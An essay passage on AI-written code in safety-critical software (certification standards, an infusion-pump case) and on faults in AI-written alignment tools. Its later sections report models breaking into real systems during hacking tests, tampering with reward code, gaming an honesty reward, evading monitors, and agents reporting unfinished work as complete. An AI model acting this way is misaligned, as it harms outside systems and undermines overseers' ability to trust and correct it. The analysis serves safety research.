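Simulation can shorten testing if a program handles few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could be tested to their target in about 1.3 years. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so simulation saves no time there. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini noted that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test equipment was sound and whether the program that judged the answers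 was correct.

Frequent revisions limit how much of this evidence can accumulate. If an agent revises a program every week and 1,000 copies run without failure between revisions, those 168,000 hours can show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

### What the standards ask for instead

Because nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, the FAA lets manufacturers use "development assurance", a planned series of steps for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The worse the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous these steps must be. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the 10⁻⁹ limit for airliners excluded software faults. Engineers can calculate the probability that a part will fail from wear, but for software they show that they followed a demanding process.

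DO-178C sets out that process for airborne software, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial systems. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at level 4, but states that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way.

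All these standards call for traceable requirements. Every requirement should link to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code should link back to a requirement. An agent can produce these links quickly, and a simple tool can confirm that none is missing, but it is harder to confirm that they are correct. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, lists writing requirements for existing code as a use of AI. A model that did this for the library program might write that February has 28 days, and the code would then trace perfectly to a wrong requirement.

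Compliance with coding rules is easier to show, because software can check most of them. Developers of critical C and C++ often follow the MISRA rules, which restrict risky uses of those languages. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used a static analyser to look for MISRA violations in C++ written by several models. The same check can be run on human code. Code that passes avoids certain dangerous practices, but it may still calculate the wrong thing.

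Test coverage also does not depend on who wrote the code. For the most critical airborne software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, should stop if there is air in the tube or if the drug is flowing too fast. Three tests are enough to show this for both conditions: one with neither problem, one with only air, and one with only fast flow. For ten conditions, the minimum is usually 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

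An agent can write tests until they cover all the code, but full coverage does not reveal a condition that everyone forgot. If the pump should also stop when the tube is blocked, the three tests still cover all the existing code. The expected results also have to come from the requirements, because if an agent works them out from the code, its tests will confirm whatever the code does.

Independent review is the kind of evidence that depends most on assumptions about people. For the most critical software, someone other than the author has to verify the work. We can reasonably hope that a second engineer will misread the requirements in different places from the first, and she can ask him why he wrote something. If a model wrote the code, a second session of the same model may repeat the first one's mistake, and the model's explanation of the code may be plausible but made up. The engineer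 who gave the model its instructions isn't clearly independent either, since the mistake may have been in the instructions.

### Qualifying the tool or checking its output

Under DO-178C, developers who rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it must first qualify the tool, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that verifies code automatically, describes what the companion document, DO-330, requires for qualification. Developers must specify exactly what the tool should do and where its abilities end, plan how to verify that, track its faults, and ensure that everyone uses the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's abilities may need to be qualified again.

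That is hard even for a research tool with a precise purpose. For a language model, the first step may be impossible, because nobody could verify a requirement like "writes correct code for any request in English". The same request can produce different code on different days. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025), a set of slides from a company that sells AI tools for such projects, calls DO-330 qualification infeasible for language models and concludes that people must trace and review what the models produce. ELISA's slides likewise call for a human in the loop until the qualification standards change.

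These obstacles concern trust in the tool. Once a model has written a program and the code no longer changes, the program is as predictable as any other, and engineers can verify it without knowing how the model works. They then save time on writing the code but not on verifying it.

A trusted tool could also check the code. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, describe a system in which a language model drafts Java code and established modelling and proof tools accept or reject it. They note that AI-written proofs have mostly used languages such as Dafny and Lean, which industrial developers of critical software don't use. They call their system only a step toward certification. The developer never has to read the formal models, so someone else must make sure that the requirements in them are right.

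### What regulators have said

Regulators have written much more about AI that runs inside products than about AI that writes the products' code. The two raise different problems. A pump that queries a language model for a dose may give different doses for the same inputs, while a pump whose dose calculator was written by a model runs the same program every time.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has come closest to a rule for AI tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Without such verification, anyone who relies on the output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper covers AI tools in general and doesn't mention code, but the principle would allow a model to write flight software as long as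 people independently verify all of it. EASA also warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA's detailed proposal of November 2025 covers aviation systems containing AI that learns from data, and leaves generative AI to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In the United States, JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* found no FAA rule or circular in mid-2026 for assessing an aircraft that AI had helped to design. JDA, a consultancy, expects the agency to hold AI-generated design data to the existing safety requirements. It was writing about aircraft design, but the same approach would also suit code.

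In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain generative AI. It suggests assessing their competence in a way loosely modelled on how doctors train and take examinations. This makes sense for a device that gives medical advice but is of little use for assessing a conventional program written by a model. The standard for medical software, IEC 62304, is under revision. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft extends the standard's scope to more healthcare software and AI. ISS's *IEC 62304 ED2*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, shows that the revision was still at an early draft stage in spring 2026.

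For cars and industrial systems, the most relevant document may be ISO 22440, a draft international standard. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026). The same slides list ED-324, a new aviation standard for AI planned for publication at the end of 2026.

Companies that make safety-critical products already use AI to write code, but it is unclear how much of that code reaches certified software. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes an engineer who uses an AI assistant to produce software in seconds, but does not say that any of it runs in an aircraft's certified systems. *Generation and Verification* (2026) reports a pilot on active C and C++ projects at the car-parts maker AUMOVIO, with an assistant that could write and check code. Developers used it most for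 checking, often on existing code. They did not fully trust its output despite good scores, and they preferred the faster version of the assistant because it let them keep up with reviews.

Approved products may also contain AI-written code that nobody has announced. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) says that the FDA sees only the documents, risk analysis and test evidence that describe a device's code, never the code itself.

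### Has human code ever met the standard?

Process evidence never proved a failure rate for human code either, so a supporter of AI-written code may ask why anyone should expect more of AI-written code. Littlewood and Strigini summed up DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting another method that was insufficient. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the standard shows about a system's reliability.

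Human-written aviation software has an excellent record in service, but that record is the result of standards, experienced engineers, cautious habits and slow change combined. Nobody knows how much each of these contributed, so we can't tell how much of that success would continue if a model replaced the engineers who write the code. Past success is a guide only if the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar software projects are.

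Even close resemblance would support only modest claims. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and one began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

By Laplace's rule of succession, a system that has succeeded in all ten of its trials has a one in twelve chance of failing the next. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 takes 998 successes without a failure, far more than any team could achieve with flight control systems.

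AI could eventually do better here, because a company can have one model write 1,000 small programs under identical conditions and measure how many are sound. No human team could repeat an experiment that often. The experiment still could not measure very low failure rates, which show up only over years of use, and the company would have to repeat it for each new model.

The objection undermines one argument for a ban, that AI-written code cannot meet a standard that human code has met. But it doesn't justify trusting a component just because its paperwork is complete.

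In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested that process evidence better supports a claim that a program is probably perfect than a claim about its failure rate, because good practice aims to remove every defect. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 99% sure that a program contains no dangerous defects. Then there is at most a 1% chance that it will fail dangerously, however long it runs. Such confidence is unrealistic for a large program but may be reasonable for a few dozen lines with a proof.

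### Exclude it, treat it the same, or ask for more

Some people would keep AI-written code out of critical systems. Innolitics disagrees, but reports that many regulatory consultants consider such code too opaque and too hard to trace to requirements. Wei and Zhu say that "vibe coding", accepting a model's code with minimal review, offers no path to certification. That is a good argument against skipping review, but not against using AI-written code that people have reviewed thoroughly.

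Innolitics argues that AI-written code should face the same requirements as human code, because no code is compliant without supporting evidence. The company helps clients get medical devices approved, so it has a commercial interest in this view. It points out that the FDA accepted earlier changes in software development that many people had expected it to reject, such as working in short cycles. But people still wrote the code after those changes, so the changes are imperfect precedents for AI-written code.

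Innolitics illustrates its approach with a hypothetical program that detects signs of heart failure, which cardiologists wrote using an AI model. Engineers document what the program should do, analyse the risks, add code around it to reject bad input and results outside the expected range, and then test the whole system. This is sensible, but the added code would not catch a wrong answer within the expected range, so the tests of the program itself have to be very good.

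A third group would ask for more evidence for AI-written code than for human code. AI can produce changes faster than people can understand them, and the program, its tests and its safety checks may all be based on the same misunderstanding, which testing may not reveal. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the programs failed independently would underestimate the risk of a joint failure several hundredfold.

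### An infusion pump

Suppose a company is designing an infusion pump with three main pieces of software: a display, a dose calculator and a cut-off that stops the pump if the drug flows too fast. IEC 62304 currently puts software in class A if it cannot injure anyone, class B if it can cause minor injury, and class C if it can cause serious injury or death. The draft revision would merge B and C into one level, so the company would have to make finer distinctions itself.

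Different parts of the display belong in different classes. A defect in the battery symbol or the menu colours is a nuisance, but the nurse also uses the display to confirm the dose, and a misplaced decimal point there could kill someone. The company could therefore treat the confirmation screen as critical and let AI write the rest, subject to ordinary testing. This works only if the hardware or operating system prevents the less critical code from changing the dose in memory.

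The dose calculator turns a prescription into a flow rate:

rate = dose × weight × 60 / concentration.

A 70-kilogram patient prescribed 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute of a drug containing 1,600 micrograms per millilitre needs 5 × 70 × 60/1,600, or about 13.1 millilitres an hour. If the pump also accepts weights in pounds but its program does not convert them to kilograms, entering the same patient's weight as 154 pounds makes the pump deliver 28.9 millilitres an hour, 2.2 times the right dose.

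Unlike flight control, this function is easy to test statistically. Showing with 99% confidence that it goes wrong less than once in 100,000 infusions takes about 460,000 realistic cases, which a computer can run very quickly. Knowing the right answers is harder. If one model writes both the calculator and the program that checks it, both programs may omit the conversion and agree on all 460,000 cases. A few dozen examples that a pharmacist has worked out by hand, including some in pounds, would reveal the mistake.

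The cut-off is much simpler. It has its own flow sensor and processor, and closes a valve when the flow exceeds a limit, say 50 millilitres an hour for this drug. If each simulated demand takes ten seconds, the company can run 46,000 in just over five days. If the cut-off passed them all, the company would have 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. That is enough for level 4 of IEC 61508, provided the simulated demands are realistic and the hardware is equally reliable. The program is also small enough to prove correct.

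The value of the cut-off depends on its independence. Suppose that the calculator orders a flow above the limit once in 100,000 infusions, and that there is a 1% chance that the cut-off contains a dangerous defect. Assume the worst, that a defective cut-off misses every one of these errors. The chance of a large overdose is then

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million infusions.

If hospitals give five million infusions a year with these pumps, the company should expect one such overdose every two years on average, compared with 50 a year without the cut-off. But if the same model wrote both programs and misread the same unit in each, the 1% no longer applies. The cut-off might miss every large overdose caused by that misreading, and there could again be close to 50 a year.

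The cut-off also can't make up for a poor calculator. It would not catch the unconverted pounds, because 28.9 is below its limit of 50. It can't help a patient who gets too little of the drug either, and suddenly stopping some drugs is itself dangerous.

| Part | What a defect could do | Who could write it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and battery symbol | Annoy the nurse | AI | Ordinary tests, separation from the critical parts |
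| Confirmation screen | Lead the nurse to approve a wrong dose | AI | Independent human review, checks that the screen shows the calculator's numbers |
| Dose calculator | Give too much or too little of the drug | AI | The pharmacist's examples, independent human review, full test coverage, a proof |
| Cut-off | Let a large overdose continue | A person who has not worked on the calculator | Simulated demands, a proof, separate hardware |

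None of the three positions suits the whole pump. A complete ban would make the menus slower to write without making patients much safer. For the menus, it is reasonable to ask for the same evidence as for human code. For the calculator, if AI could write both the code and the expected answers, the company should also require answers from a source outside the model. The case for excluding AI is strongest for the cut-off. An engineer can write its few dozen lines in a day or two, so AI would save little time, and using it would risk the independence that makes the cut-off useful. AI could still help by searching the finished code for defects.

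The company also has to limit how often it changes each part. It can update the menus every month if the separation holds. A new version of the calculator should go through all its tests and reviews again, even if the change took an agent only a minute. The cut-off should hardly ever change, so that its years of use in hospitals keep adding to the evidence.

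## How far should alignment research depend on AI-written tools?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave safely, can let AI write most of their tools, but they should not let one model write a safety test, check it and interpret the result on its own. A faulty safety test often gives a reassuring result, so nobody looks for the fault. AI companies have disclosed several serious faults in alignment tools, though it is usually unknown whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The evidence consists of individual cases, and nobody has published defect densities or failure rates for these tools.

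### The tools and who writes them

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program called the reward code scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task has an environment, made up of the files, tools and network connections the model can use. Researchers test the trained model with an evaluation harness, a program that sets tasks, records transcripts of what the model does and counts the results. Monitors, many of them language models, search transcripts for misbehaviour. Interpretability code examines the numbers inside a model for clues to how it reaches its answers.

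Company-wide figures suggest that AI now writes much of this software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, both of which are common in research tools. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI writes 75% of Google's new code and that people then review it. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer write any code, but these few enthusiasts may not be typical.

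None of these figures is specific to safety tools. However, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes wide use of Claude Mythos Preview in model training, security and safeguards, so the model almost certainly wrote some of the code in safety tools.

### Good news from a broken test

When a shop's payment program crashes, customers complain. A safety test has no customers, and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

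Suppose researchers have 1,000 transcripts of a model at work, and the model misbehaved in 20 of them, or 2%. The program that loads the transcripts has a parsing error that makes it skip some very long files. The model misbehaved mostly in long sessions, so the program skips 15 of the 20 bad transcripts and none of the good ones. A monitor then finds the remaining five, and the harness reports a rate of

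5/985 ≈ 0.5%.

The program didn't crash or show an error message, yet the model looks four times safer than it is. Skipping 15 transcripts at random would have lost only 0.3 bad ones on average and hardly changed the rate. The fault distorts the rate so much because it affects the same long sessions in which the model misbehaves.

Researchers who hoped for a low rate will probably accept a result of 0.5%, but would check for bugs if it were 8%. Over time, this habit can unintentionally bias a whole set of tools. Suppose the tools have 100 faults, half of which make models look safer than they are and half more dangerous. If researchers find 90% of the alarming faults but only 30% of the reassuring ones, 5 alarming and 35 reassuring faults remain, so seven in eight of the remaining faults make models look too safe.

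Faults in reward code can also change the model itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with flaws that let it score well by cheating. In later simulations, the model tampered with its own reward code and attacked simulated outside systems. The training used a high concentration of flawed environments, so the experiment doesn't show what a few among many good ones would do. But Anthropic has found that defects in training environments contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour.

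### Faults that companies have disclosed

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking skills, broke into other organisations' systems. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was installed on 15 systems. Anthropic blames the models as well as the setup, because the models acted recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

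The search for these incidents was faulty too. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the missed runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then found the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

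Another fault made it harder to trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Many safety researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the reward depends on the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning away from the reward code, but in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, a technical error gave the code access to it. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

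*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic had accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) at least twice. OpenAI made a similar mistake, which it discovered by building an automatic detection system and running it on past training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found no clear sign of harm to the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

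The best-documented faulty grader is in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

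If all 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room to measure progress. Models could also score too highly because they had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI audited problems that its model tended to fail, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct code. The audit did not cover the problems the model passed, which is where tests that accept wrong code would mostly be. Similarly, someone who examines only the disappointing results of a safety test will miss the faults in the test that hide misbehaviour.

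| Fault | Consequence | Who wrote or did the faulty part |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection in hacking tests | Models attacked real systems | Irregular supplied it; AI's part is unknown |
| Incomplete search for incidents | Anthropic first reported three incidents instead of four | AI agents did the search |
| Reward code that saw the reasoning, at Anthropic and OpenAI | The reasoning may be less trustworthy | Unknown |
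| Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified | The benchmark rejected correct code | Almost certainly people |

These cases don't show that AI-written tools are worse than human ones. The SWE-bench tests came from changes to open-source projects, and the benchmark was released in 2023, before coding agents were in common use. In the one case where AI's role is known, agents carried out a search, and it is unclear whether a person in the same hurry would have done better.

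### When a model helps to judge its successor

If a model misunderstands what honesty requires, it may give misleading answers and also write a test that accepts them, just as an agent that misreads a task may repeat the error in both the program and its tests.

Models already judge one another's work. Anthropic's figures for how often its coding agent succeeds come from a Claude model that assesses each session. Another Claude model compared the next steps researchers took in 129 sessions with those Claude Mythos Preview suggested, and rated the suggestions better 64% of the time. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was about to go off course, so this doesn't mean that Claude's suggestions are usually better. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated Claude's suggestions better only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't always favour Claude, though it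 may still have a smaller bias.

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a similar problem with compilers in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need the old version to build the new one. Thompson's harmless example was the symbol `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab, character number 11 in the standard list. To add the symbol to a compiler, a programmer first writes the number 11 in its source code and builds it. The programmer can then replace 11 with `\v` in the source, because the working compiler already translates `\v` as 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiled version passes it on to the next.

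Suppose the programmer had typed 12 by mistake. Once `\v` replaced the number, every later compiler built this way would have the wrong character, and nobody could find the mistake by reading the source. Thompson then showed how a programmer could use the same method to hide a secret way into a computer, and concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not write themselves.

A model that grades the training of its successor could pass on a mistake in much the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers to its answers. Engineers went back to a version from before the model had learned this and changed the training environments, which lost them three days of training. If they had missed the problem, the finished model might have treated disclaimers as a sign of honesty when it graded the next one.

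The comparison with compilers has limits. A compiler copies the number 11 exactly, whereas each new model also learns from much other material, which may weaken or strengthen an inherited mistake. People also see the models' answers and may notice errors. A model could in principle introduce faults on purpose, but ordinary mistakes already make independent checks necessary.

### More checking, and more to check

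The best argument for relying on AI is that people can't do all the checking. After Anthropic found the fourth hacking incident, it searched 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to review that many. The search found no other incidents as severe as the four already known. It did find those four again, which is modest evidence that it worked.

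AI can also find faults that skilled programmers miss. Anthropic estimated that an automatic review by Claude would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. The review would have missed the rest, and the estimate doesn't account for false alarms. But alignment research has few experienced people, and their time is better spent deciding what to test than writing programs that read files.

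But AI also increases the amount of work to check. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. By the spring, Anthropic was also producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to those in use for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic traced the leaks of reasoning into training to several misconfigurations. It also found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time, which can happen without AI but takes longer.

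Anthropic's staff also know what kinds of mistakes to expect. The *Alignment Risk Update* lists some that Mythos Preview often made, including vulnerable code, exaggerated research results and simple errors that made a safety method look less promising than it was. Such an error could lead researchers to abandon a method that works. Redwood Research adds that current models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, so they seem likely to miss problems like the leak of reasoning.

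How far researchers rely on AI should depend on the consequences of an error, as with the parts of the infusion pump. If an AI-written script draws a graph badly, somebody will probably notice and lose an hour, but a company may release a dangerous model if a harness miscounts misbehaviour. An agent's assurance that the harness works is little help, since agents often report unfinished work as complete.

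### Planting known errors

Researchers can test a tool by giving it cases whose answers they already know. In the invented example, the loading program skips three-quarters of the bad transcripts. Suppose researchers add five more bad transcripts, as long as the real ones, and each has the same chance of getting through. The chance that all five do is

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024,

so this cheap test would almost certainly reveal the fault. It would fail if the researchers wrote five short transcripts by hand, because the program would load them all.

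Anthropic similarly tested part of its training monitor on a set of known ways of cheating, and the monitor reliably caught about 90% of them. In another test, staff added five transcripts of misbehaviour to a day's traffic, and the second stage of a different monitoring system flagged four to researchers. Even if those five transcripts are representative, the sample is so small that the system's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, at 95% confidence.

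Real incidents make better test cases than invented ones. The same monitoring system had flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but its second stage did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic later tested newer monitors on its hacking incidents. They would have missed the worst one, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the systems it attacked as simulated.

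Some faults can be found without knowing the right answer. To check whether reward code can see the reasoning, Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in some transcripts and scoring them again. The scores should stay the same, apart from any random variation in the grader. Redwood also thinks that reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random samples would probably have exposed the leak. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that at least one of them is among the 100 is

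1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

An earlier leak at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random samples would have at most a 1% chance of including an affected one. The automatic test is more useful for such rare errors because a computer can run it on millions of transcripts.

### A second version and a small core

A second team can write the tool again from a written description. If its version of the harness gives 2% and the first gives 0.5%, at least one of them is wrong. This takes much less work with AI, but programs by different models often share mistakes, as the missile-interceptor experiment showed. The check is safer if a person or an older tool supplies the second version, and if the teams compare intermediate counts as well as final scores. Both teams will still make the same mistake if the description is wrong.

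Running an existing test on different computers can also expose problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems that Epoch AI has validated on its own systems.

People can't read every line of an AI-written harness, but they can read the part that decides the result. In the example, that part might be 50 lines that load the transcripts, apply the monitor's verdicts and count them. AI could write everything else, including the graphs and the code that starts the tests. The short part should also report how many transcripts it could not read, so that anyone can check that the numbers add up:

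980 good + 5 bad + 15 unread = 1,000.

Human reviewers can also miss errors. Three experts independently reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem in 2024 but still approved at least 82 faulty ones. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. The short part therefore needs tests with planted errors as well as careful readers.

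### Proving the simple parts

A proof could establish that the three counts always add up to the number of transcripts, whatever the files contain. A proof could also establish that the reward does not depend on the reasoning. If R is the reward for a task q, reasoning c and answer a, the requirement is

R(q, c, a) = R(q, c′, a)

for any other reasoning c′. This is easiest to prove if one short, shared function removes the reasoning before any reward code receives the transcript. Engineers then have to verify only that function, and make sure every environment uses it, instead of checking hundreds of separate programs. Since the freeze, Anthropic has required all rewards and environments to follow a common specification, and has added technical measures against this kind of leak.

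Even with a correct proof, the reward code could still read some of a model's reasoning, because it has to read the answer and, as Redwood Research points out, models sometimes do part of their reasoning there. Also, nobody can prove that a test for honesty measures honesty, because there is no agreed formal definition of it.

### Changing the model and the test together

If AI keeps rewriting the tools, the model and the test harness may both have changed since the last test. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 2% of sessions under the old harness, and the new model misbehaves in 0.5% under a new one. The new model may be safer, or the new harness may be missing misbehavior because of a parsing error. Researchers can check by running the new harness on the old model's transcripts. If the old model's rate also drops to 0.5%, they should look for a fault in the harness before concluding that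 the new model is safer.
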